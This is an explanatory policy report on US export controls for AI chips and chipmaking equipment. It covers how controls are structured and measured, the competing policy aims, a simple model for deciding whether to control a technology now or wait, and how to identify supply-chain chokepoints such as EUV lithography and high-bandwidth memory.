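# Designing export controls on chips and chipmaking when the critical technologies are not yet known

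## How chip export controls work and why their scope is uncertain

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a licence, to send an item, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles most export controls on civilian technology, issues the rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said they are meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance. It reasoned that AI models trained on advanced chips can help in designing and using weapons.

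Chips are better suited to export controls than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and send. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that chips are physical goods that a government can detect, withhold and count. A few firms also dominate several of the steps in making them. However, officials must specify what they are controlling before they know which chips, memory or chipmaking machines will matter most to AI in five years, and a rule that covers the wrong technology gives up trade for very little benefit.

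### The supply chain of an AI chip

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps in numerous countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University. These steps fall into a few stages. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, is an example of an advanced chip.

The first step in making a chip is designing it. NVIDIA (2020) reports that its A100 chip has 54.2 billion transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to manufacture them.

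Chipmaking depends on specialised tools. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can achieve some of the same results by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Other machines deposit thin films, etch them away, implant ions and measure the result. Each tool contains optics, light sources, pumps and ordinary chips from outside suppliers. The tools also use materials such as photomasks, which carry the pattern, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that receive it.

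A factory, or "fab", runs the wafers through all of these machines. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a length, such as 14, 7 or 5 nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC of Taiwan made the A100 on a 7 nm process. Because of rising costs, only a few firms can make chips at the newest generation, which is a large part of why controls on fabs and their tools can work.

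The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The A100 carries five stacks, which together deliver 1,555 gigabytes per second. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an expensive processor sits idle without that flow of data. It also cites an estimate by the industry analyst Dylan Patel that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

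Advanced packaging mounts the processor and memory on a shared base, close enough together for thousands of short connections to run between them. HBM production depends on a related technique that makes vertical connections through the memory chips.

Finished processors go into servers, where fast links let many of them work on one problem. An A100 can exchange data with neighbouring processors at 600 gigabytes per second. A leading data centre may hold 100,000 processors and cost billions of dollars. Customers can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country, so a chip that never enters China can still do work for a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) cited this way around the shipping controls as the reason for a new rule in November 2026.

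A government can intervene at any of these stages, and its choice affects how soon the control takes effect. Withholding finished chips reduces the computing power a country can buy this year, while withholding lithography machines limits only what its own fabs can make later. Khan considered options from lithography to cloud computing. He preferred to control the tools and allow the export of most chips for peaceful commercial use. The 2022 US rules restricted both tools and chips.

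### The parts of a control

A typical control has four parts: a description of the item, a set of destinations, a licence requirement, and a policy for reviewing applications. One example is entry 3A090 on the US control list, which covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives its text. The entry describes chips by measured properties rather than product names, so it covers any chip above certain values, whoever designed it and whatever its maker calls it. This includes graphics processors, custom AI accelerators and reprogrammable chips.

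The countries covered have changed more than once. Under the current rule, exporters need a licence to send these chips to three overlapping groups of countries, one of which consists of China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS has also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there end up in China, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Deliveries to qualifying US-owned users in those five countries are exempt.

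Whether goods that need a licence can be exported depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which in practice comes close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application individually. In 2023 BIS also adopted a presumption of approval for many other destinations, but not for companies with a parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

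Regulators can change a control's effect by revising the licence review policy, even if the item description stays the same. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. One condition was that the chip be commercially available in the United States. The H200 still needed a licence.

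Four other devices extend or limit the reach of the list:

- The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, for instance, because both companies use US tools in all their chip production.
- The de minimis rule exempts foreign-made goods whose controlled US content is below a set share. The usual share is 25 percent of the value, though for some goods it is zero.
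- An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, whatever its specifications. Since 2022 one such control has barred US firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips.
- The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS added 140 of them in December 2024 alone.

### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 rests mainly on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power:

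TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. This step makes up most of the computation in AI models. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

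The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't lower a chip's score by switching to shorter numbers if speed rises in proportion. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. Using that figure would double the A100's TPP, but BIS counts only the dense figure.

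The second number divides the first by the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the area of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made with the non-planar transistors of newer processes. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, and dividing the chip's TPP by that area gives a density of about 6.04. A manufacturer could get under a limit on TPP by splitting one large chip into several small ones and selling them together, but this would not change the density.

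The A100's TPP is 4 percent above the entry's main threshold of 4,800, close enough to suggest that the drafters had this chip in mind. TPP measures theoretical peak performance, so a processor that spends half its time waiting for data can have the same TPP as one that never waits. It also leaves out memory capacity, so the 40- and 80-gigabyte versions of NVIDIA's A100 have the same TPP.

### Three separate uncertainties

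The US has changed its rules several times since BIS issued the first of them on 7 October 2022. BIS widened them a year later and added HBM and more chipmaking tools in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, as JD Supra reported, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The change in review policy followed in January 2026. The rule of November 2026 introduced the control on remote access and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

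Politics explains part of these changes. But even a government with a fixed purpose would have had to keep revising its controls, because their scope depends on three predictions: which hardware AI will need, which input to that hardware will be scarce, and what the target country will be able to make itself. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The chip features that matter most for AI change as some parts of a chip improve faster than others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked Nvidia's data-centre processors through 2025 and found that speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade at those rates, arithmetic speed grows nearly 130-fold and bandwidth about 8-fold, so memory is increasingly likely to limit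 the processor's performance. Over the same period, Nvidia's designs gave less priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing relies on. A control based on 64-bit speed would have become less relevant to AI even if suppliers and Chinese fabs had not changed at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has started to look beyond arithmetic. Its relaxed review policy of January 2026 requires total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second as well as a TPP below 21,000 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

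A component can become scarce even when the need for it is already clear. US controls on AI chips, for example, did much to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a bottleneck for China. Khan's 2021 summary named the chokepoints in China's chip supply, which are necessary steps that few countries or firms can supply and that are slow to replace. It listed advanced tools, photomasks and photoresists, design software and licensed designs, but not HBM, although the A100 already used five stacks of it. While Chinese companies could buy complete AI chips, the memory came with them. Once the United States restricted the chips, a company like Huawei that wanted to build its own had to find HBM separately. It went to the same three producers as everyone else, mostly Samsung.

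The target's own abilities are perhaps the hardest of the three to judge from outside. In January 2021 Khan described Chinese production at 14 nm as small in volume and put it three generations and six years behind the leading edge. By the end of 2024 SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, was producing 7 nm chips, including AI processors for Huawei. It had no EUV machines. It had used immersion DUV and multipatterning. EUV had not become any easier to get, and AI had not stopped needing advanced chips, but Chinese engineers had found a way round with more steps in it. (How many good chips that route yields, and at what cost, is another matter, and a 7 nm process was by then well behind the leading edge.)

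A control works only if all three judgements are right, so guesses about distant technologies are unreliable. If an official is 70 percent confident of each judgement and the three are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. For a chip already in use in large AI data centres, the need and the scarcity are close to certain, so the chance is nearer 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is too generous because a country that loses access to something has a strong reason to learn to make it. Even so, a control on a distant technology is less likely to work than one on a chip already in use.

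### Controlling what exists or what is coming

A short-horizon export control is based on products and bottlenecks that already exist, while an anticipatory control covers a technology that people expect to be important but whose importance is not yet established.

Short-horizon controls tend to come late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) went on sale in 2015 and Nvidia began using it in data-centre processors in 2016, but the US imposed no country-wide control on it until December 2024. By then, Chinese firms had bought massive volumes. Even much shorter delays matter, because a later rule cannot recover goods already delivered. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule had given them too little time to prepare, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

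Anticipatory controls avoid that problem but may restrict the wrong technology. An official in 2016 could in principle have restricted HBM eight years early, but would have had to pick it out from all the other components that looked promising at the time, and the control list would also have included components that came to nothing. Each of those extra restrictions has a cost. In comments on the October 2022 rule, one party warned that firms unsure of complex rules would "over-comply" and drop legitimate sales, and a member of Congress passed on a constituent's view that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Exporters have an interest in making these arguments, though BIS said it shared the concern about controls that put only US companies at a disadvantage. Unlike controls on a chip that AI developers already depend on, controls on a technology that never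 becomes important bring no benefit to offset the cost.

Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. This applies both to officials who rely on short-horizon controls, who have to notice quickly when a new input becomes scarce, and to those who list technologies early, who have to be willing to remove them later.

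## Setting the aim and deciding whether to control now or wait

Whether a chip belongs on a control list depends on what the government wants the list to achieve. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market in late 2023, keeping its computing power low enough to pass the US limits. The chip still had strong memory, which suits it to inference, the work of running AI models after training. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales. *Back to the Future*, a note published that month by the research firm Rhodium Group, recounts that officials argued the chip would keep Chinese developers on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Critics replied that China was short of computing power for inference and that the H20 would supply it. The two sides could agree on every fact about the chip and still disagree about selling it, because the officials' aim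 was to keep China dependent on American technology, while the critics wanted to keep it behind in AI.

Chip controls have four main aims: to deny specific military uses, keep the largest possible lead in AI, keep the rival dependent on foreign suppliers, and gain a fixed number of years. Officials would treat the same goods quite differently depending on which one of these aims they held.

| Aim | Best AI chip, civilian buyer | Chip slightly better than China's own | Chipmaking tools | When the control must take effect |
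|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Sell, if the buyer has no military ties | Sell, on the same condition | Sell to civilian fabs | Before each sale |
| Keep the largest lead | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | At once, and indefinitely |
| Keep the rival dependent | Withhold or delay | Sell | Withhold | Over many years |
| Buy a fixed number of years | Withhold until the date | Withhold if large numbers would matter before the date | Withhold those that would raise output before the date | Within months |

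### What each aim brings into scope

Denying military uses sounds like the narrowest aim, and for goods designed for weapons it is. The United States has blocked those exports to China for decades. The October 2022 rule went further and covered ordinary commercial goods. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, explained the reasoning: weapons designers need advanced computers, so the chips in those computers, the tools that make the chips and the technicians who service the tools all come into scope. (Kevin Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017.)

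Governments have to judge how many steps back from the weapon their controls should reach. In 2022 the Dutch government was willing to stop goods bound for military users, but Rasser and Wolf thought it saw tools for making commercial chips as too indirect a threat. In March 2023 it announced wider controls on chipmaking equipment. By then it was assessing licences against three goals, only the first of which is about weapons. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) lists them as preventing undesirable end uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and keeping Dutch technological leadership.

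In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the older "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

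An official who wants the largest possible lead has no natural place to stop adding controls, because almost any useful component adds something to the lead. That includes a component that only becomes important in 2032, so this aim gives the strongest reason for anticipatory controls. Controls also widen without being changed. The October 2022 rule tried to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, and East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023) pointed out that a fixed threshold covers more goods over time, which makes enforcement harder and raises costs for US producers. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, objects that 16/14 nm was not advanced even in 2022, when leading firms were already producing at 7 and 5 nm. That is a good objection if the aim was to protect the newest technology, but a threshold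 several generations behind the frontier would fit the aim of the largest possible lead.

Keeping the rival dependent calls for a mixture of selling and withholding. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, proposed to deny China the lithography machines for making chips at 45 nm and below while still selling it chips for peaceful commercial use. The order mattered to them. If foreign chips disappeared while Chinese fabs could still buy tools, those fabs would inherit the customers, so they thought controls on chips might be unwise until the tool controls had reduced China's capacity. In their scenario Chinese firms lose all their production at 45 nm and below, and their share of world capacity, adjusted for quality, falls from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. (This is what would follow if the controls worked completely, and not a forecast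 that they would.)

The Trump administration revived the idea of keeping China dependent on American chips. In July 2025, Quartz reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" and the United States one step ahead of what China could build. An export threshold with this aim has to track what China can produce, regardless of what the best American chip can do. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed such a threshold, under which the United States would sell only chips marginally better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities. The committee also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of the American level. The cap serves a different aim, keeping a lead, and the two aims conflict because a customer who can't buy enough American chips has a reason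 to buy Huawei's as well.

Keeping buyers dependent also requires their cooperation. Rhodium Group noted that if Washington releases a better chip each time Huawei improves, Beijing has another reason to support Huawei. Rhodium thought the strategy was arguably workable before October 2022 but not since, because Chinese firms now expect to be cut off again and will hedge against it even while they buy.

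The most modest aim is to delay a rival by a fixed number of years. On 9 December 2026 The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the AI Overwatch Act within days, as part of the annual defence bill. The act is meant to block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, suggests a rolling version, in which US chipmakers wait 6 or 12 months after a chip's release before taking Chinese orders. An 18-month ban could set the rival back by less than 18 months if buyers have stockpiles or rent chips abroad, or by more if they lose ground that takes years to recover. But the officials who write such a rule need to predict only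 which technologies will matter before it expires, and today's products are a fairly good guide to the next 18 months.

Whether to control chips or tools depends on how soon the control has to work. A ban on chips takes effect within months, while a ban on tools takes years because machines already in a factory keep running. Khan and Flynn expected China's to wear out gradually. Tool controls can act quickly if they also stop suppliers from servicing the machines. In 2018 the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua was still installing equipment in a new $6 billion fab when the United States restricted it. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff at once, and production halted. An established fab with its own experienced engineers would be harder to stop.

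### Narrow controls, broad controls and the question of timing

A "small yard, high fence" policy places strict controls on a small number of technologies and leaves trade in the rest open. ITIF defends it on economic grounds. Chipmaking has huge fixed costs, so the firm with the larger market can spend more on the next generation. A sale to China therefore helps an American firm by paying for its research and denying that revenue to a Chinese competitor. ITIF would ban sales to organisations that threaten national security, apply its waiting period to other Chinese buyers and impose few other controls.

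It concedes that the hard part is deciding how small the yard should be. In its view, the Biden administration kept enlarging the yard and the Trump administration never settled on a size. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, traces the problem to the start, when officials promised a small yard while describing computing, biotechnology and clean energy as matters of national security. However, Sullivan's September 2022 speech presents those three fields as priorities for the whole technology strategy, including investment, and its passage on export controls gives only logic and memory chips as examples. Triolo would now redraw the boundary at Nvidia's coming Rubin or Feynman generations and at 3 or 2 nm manufacturing, and revise it regularly. That would be a very pure short-horizon control, and it would let Chinese firms buy almost everything that American AI companies were using two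 years earlier.

The case for broad and early controls rests on how hard it is to pick the right moment. Rasser and Wolf argued that the best date is very hard to guess because China hides its progress and joint research is shrinking, and that new methods might reduce AI's need for chips before that date arrived. They were answering the argument that a later cut-off might hurt China more, since the computing power behind the largest AI models was doubling roughly every ten months. Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. He wanted controls on tools for chips as old as 28 nm, and he raised the option of restricting the power supplies, vacuum systems and other parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. He compared the goal to stopping China from becoming OPEC rather than cutting off its oil. He granted that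 export controls usually delay an adversary from acquiring technology and seldom prevent it altogether.

Rasser and Wolf defended prompt action on processors and tools that already mattered. Their doubts about forecasting support such action, but weigh against early controls on unproven technologies, because an official who can't predict when a known chip will matter most is unlikely to be better at predicting which unknown component will matter most.

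A third group thinks the answer depends on whether AI becomes decisive before China can make its own advanced chips. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics centre, argues that controls are worthwhile if it does and may backfire if AI takes longer. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, supports controls and expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks chip bans mostly create competitors to American firms. He would lift them and tighten controls on chipmaking tools. ITIF (2025) also called tool controls, coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, far more effective than blanket bans on chips.

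Suppose, for illustration, that China would become self-sufficient in ten years without controls and in seven with them, because the controls spur it on. If AI becomes decisive in three years, the faster progress doesn't matter, because China will still be dependent either way. If AI takes eight years, China will have been self-sufficient for a year with controls, but would still be two years short without them. Amodei's side of the argument requires only that China can run far fewer good models, even if it can build or copy them. This is why people who expect AI to matter soon tend to want controls on inference chips like the H20 too.

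### A simple model of acting now or waiting

All of these positions involve a guess about what delay would cost. A small model makes the guess explicit. Take one item, and call it critical if AI comes to depend on it, it is scarce, and the rival can't make it. Then let:

- p be the chance that the item proves critical
- V be the benefit of controlling it now, if it does
- W be the benefit of controlling it only once officials know that it is critical
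- F be the cost of controlling it needlessly, if it never becomes critical

V and W are net of the costs of the control. A government that acts now gains V with probability p and loses F otherwise. A government that waits gains W with probability p, and otherwise neither gains nor loses. The expected values are:

Control now = pV − (1 − p)F

Wait = pW

Controlling now is better when pV − (1 − p)F > pW. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(F + V − W) > F, and so:

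p > F ÷ (F + V − W)

This assumes that V is larger than W. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing and no probability justifies acting early.

For example, let F = 2, V = 10 and W = 6. The threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 10 − 6), or one third, so the government should control some items that will probably turn out not to matter. If W is 9 instead, a late control does nearly as well as an early one, and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 10 − 9), or two thirds. At p = 0.5, controlling now is worth 4 in both cases, while waiting is worth 3 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

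V matters only through its difference from W, so a technology's importance is not by itself a reason to control it early. If officials could stop all sales on the day its importance became clear, and nothing useful had leaked by then, they could safely wait to control even a technology that decided the whole contest.

The value of a control depends on the government's aim. Blocking exports of a lithography machine that would take three years to raise Chinese output has almost no value to a government trying to gain 18 months, but great value to one that wants China to stay dependent on foreign chips. For the second government, banning exports of a mid-range AI chip may have a negative V, because the ban sends customers to Huawei.

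### What makes waiting costly, and what makes acting costly

Stockpiling lowers W, as it did with high-bandwidth memory, and slow rulemaking gives buyers more time to stockpile. American officials began discussing tool restrictions with the Dutch and Japanese governments after President Biden's inauguration in January 2021. About 21 months later they still had no agreement and acted alone. They can move much faster against a single company, as in April 2025, when they imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 by letter, without a published rule. When officials can act this quickly, W stays closer to V.

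Know-how is harder to take back than goods. Khan and Flynn reported that SMIC's progress to 14 nm drew on stolen intellectual property and perhaps a thousand engineers recruited from Taiwan's chip industry. A later rule can bar an engineer from working in China, but the engineer's Chinese colleagues will keep what they have learned. This suggests controlling training, servicing and technical data earlier than finished goods, which wear out and become obsolete.

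Lost sales raise F, though estimates of how much vary widely. ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker, expected the October 2022 rule to cut its sales in China by 40 percent. China accounted for about 16 percent of its $1.7 billion revenue, so the expected loss was around 6 percent of the total, or $110 million. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by ICLE, sales to customers elsewhere made up for such losses within a few quarters, and American toolmakers did very well in the two years after the rule. Demand for chips was booming at the time. F would be higher in a slump, or for a small supplier with mostly Chinese customers.

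F also includes the harm from retaliation and faster substitution. Triolo argues that every Chinese fab cut off from foreign tools gives Chinese toolmakers a place to test their own, and he blames the chip controls for Beijing's decision in April 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets. Beijing imposed that requirement during a tariff war, so the chip controls probably explain only part of the decision. Lifting a mistaken control doesn't undo this harm, since the new Chinese suppliers will still be there.

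### Where the model breaks down

Nobody knows p with much precision. At 70 percent confidence in each of the three judgements, p is about 34 percent, barely above the threshold of one third in the first example. At 65 percent confidence, p is 27 percent, which is below the threshold, so the answer reverses. The model is more useful for working out what someone would have to believe than for settling a close case.

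It also treats p as fixed, but a control can lead the rival to build a substitute. Sastry and colleagues distinguish short-term responses such as smuggling from the longer-term incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very lenient ones let evasion persist. In the earlier case where W = 6 and p = 0.5, if controlling the item now lowers the chance that it stays critical to 0.4, the value of acting falls from 4 to 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Waiting is still worth 3, so it becomes the better choice.

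The size of this effect depends on what the rival would have done anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China set out to end its dependence on foreign tools long before the United States expanded its controls. Pottinger traces China's goal of a world-leading chip industry to a 2014 government plan. Therefore, only the extra speed that a control adds to China's progress should count against it, and that is difficult to measure.

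Governments can also choose measures between a full control and none, such as requiring sellers to report who buys an item, or requiring a licence but approving most applications. These measures cost much less than F, and they raise W because officials notice sooner when purchases surge. With F = 2, V = 10 and W = 6 as before, and p = 0.3, controlling now is worth 1.6 and waiting is worth 1.8. If a reporting duty costs 0.2 and raises W to 8, waiting with the duty in place is worth 2.2, more than either. Officials can also repeat the calculation every year with a better estimate of p.

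## Finding the parts of the supply chain that are hard to replace

In the model above, an item is critical if AI comes to depend on it, it is scarce, and the rival can't make it. Nobody yet knows what AI will depend on in 2032, but officials can study the other two conditions in today's supply chain. They are looking for chokepoints, meaning items that are necessary, scarce and slow to replace.

### How to look for a chokepoint

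The first step is to map the inputs. The map has to go several levels down, because the chokepoint may be a part inside a machine, so making it is a big job. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has 5,100 suppliers and that each of its EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components.

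The next step is to measure how concentrated the supply of each input is. Analysts usually add up the market shares of the largest firms. For export controls, the number of countries matters at least as much, since a small supplier in a country that doesn't join the controls can expand to replace the lost supply. Khan therefore listed, for each candidate, the smallest group of countries that would have to act together. This was the Netherlands alone for EUV machines, the Netherlands and Japan for immersion DUV machines, and Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea for standard 300 mm silicon wafers.

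Then comes the question of whether the rival could make the product without the input, and at what cost. In 2021 Khan estimated that a country without tools for processes at 45 nm and below would be left with chips 25 times as costly as the best 5 nm ones. If it lacked only the tools for 5 nm and below, its chips would be less than twice as costly. So EUV machines were the hardest tools to replace, yet blocking them alone would have cost China fairly little at the time. (The penalty has grown since, because TSMC now makes chips at 2 nm.)

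Estimates of replacement time should run until the rival's fabs use its own version in large volumes, which can be long after the first prototype. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers began commercial production with EUV only in 2019.

The analyst also has to check foreign availability, that is, whether the rival can already get something comparable from its own firms or from a country without controls. If it can, a control mostly moves sales from one supplier to another.

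Finally, officials have to be able to detect the exports. McGuire (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that an EUV machine fills three Boeing 747s. Toolmakers also usually help to install their machines, and in 2021 Khan knew of no case of anyone diverting a chipmaking tool within China. Parts are easier to hide, and the team behind China's EUV prototype reportedly salvaged some from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through chains of intermediary companies.

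Software is even harder to monitor, and Khan worried that piracy would weaken any control on chip design software, although US firms had 96 percent of that market. Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, is less worried because fabs update the files that link a design to their production process, sometimes monthly, and check the customer's software licence when they do, so a design made on a pirated copy soon becomes useless.

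### Why Khan favoured chipmaking tools

Khan ranked the candidates by what controlling them would achieve. His first choice was to stop Chinese fabs from expanding by withholding tools, materials and the software support that lets customers design chips for those fabs. He treated controls on the software and licensed designs that Chinese chip designers use as a fallback, because they would cost American firms a lot of revenue.

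He put lithography first among the tools. Each type of lithography machine serves a narrow range of processes, so a government can block advanced production without blocking older production. A fab that can't get the lithography machine it needs has no reason to buy the rest of the production line. A government would need only one or two partner countries. He expected China to take at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine, if it ever did.

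Even so, he saw advantages in controlling the other difficult tools. If lithography were the only obstacle, China could spend billions of dollars a year in subsidies on that one problem. The United States makes no advanced lithography machines, so the Dutch and Japanese would bear the whole cost of a lithography-only policy. He thought they would be more willing to join if American toolmakers gave up sales too.

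Withholding materials such as photoresist would reduce a fab's output much sooner than withholding machines, because a fab uses these materials up as it makes chips.

Khan's judgement of lithography has held up well. When he wrote, the Chinese firm SMEE was planning to introduce a 28 nm immersion DUV machine soon. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that by July 2026, more than five years later, a different company, Shanghai Aishengna, had only just delivered its first five immersion machines, and fabs were still testing them. Khan also expected China to do better with other kinds of tools, and Chinese fabs have been buying many more domestic machines for etching, deposition and cleaning.

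### What BIS assesses

The Emerging Technology Division of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does similar work for the US government. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* lists four factors that the agency assesses for the technologies it identifies, using intelligence and global trade data: maturity, US leadership, supply chain and foreign availability. The procedure above doesn't include maturity or US leadership. Maturity matters because a technology still in the laboratory has no settled supply chain to map. US leadership affects whether Washington can act alone.

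*Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a presentation by BIS division directors Gonzalez and Koren, gives the agency's four criteria for foreign availability: the item must actually be obtainable, come from outside the United States, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. An item from a third country doesn't count as obtainable if that country requires a licence under similar controls. "Sufficient quantity" means enough for the target's military needs. That suits a policy of denying military uses, but a country could have enough chips for its military and still have far fewer than its AI companies want.

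BIS has applied the test to dry etching tools, which carve patterns into a wafer with ionised gas. In 2015 its staff visited a Chinese company that made tools meeting the control's description, and a fab that was using one. BIS then removed the national security control. By 2023 chipmakers needed newer etching tools that work with atomic precision. BIS added controls on these because they were made only in countries belonging to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that does not include China. Availability is therefore judged at a given level of performance, and the result for one kind of machine can change within eight years. The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, would require a review of chokepoints every year.

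### Four candidates compared

The table applies the two hardest measurements, concentration and replacement time, to four items. The dates are for production at commercial scale.

| Item | Who supplies it | When China could replace it | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100 percent | 2037 to 2044 | Weak: it rests on one company's history |
| Immersion DUV machines good enough for 7 nm | ASML 98.7 percent, Nikon 1.3 percent (2024, all immersion DUV) | 2032 to 2038 | Somewhat better: Chinese fabs are testing domestic machines |
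| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | Probably sooner than lithography | Very weak: a rough judgement |
| Electrostatic chucks for etching tools | Top three firms, 58 percent (2025) | Unknown, perhaps a few years | Very weak: little public evidence |

The lithography dates come from a forecast that Low, Turner and Dean wrote for the AI Futures Project, a research group. They used ASML's history as a yardstick in two ways. The first was to count how long the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, which was 30 years. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting instead from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991 gives 27 years, and adding that to 2011, when SMEE sold its first, gives the later date of 2038.

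Their second method was to match China's best machine to an old ASML model. They judged the 28 nm machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 to be about as good as ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm. At the same pace, China would get there between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the two methods together give a range of 2037 to 2044.

China could develop lithography machines faster than ASML did, because it knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML employees, has state funding, and can use AI to help with software and simulation. But its suppliers are much less experienced, and Chinese fabs prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them. This slows Chinese toolmakers, because a toolmaker learns mostly from fabs that run its machines on real wafers. Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Commercial EUV machines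 could come much later, since ASML's own were pre-commercial for 13 years.

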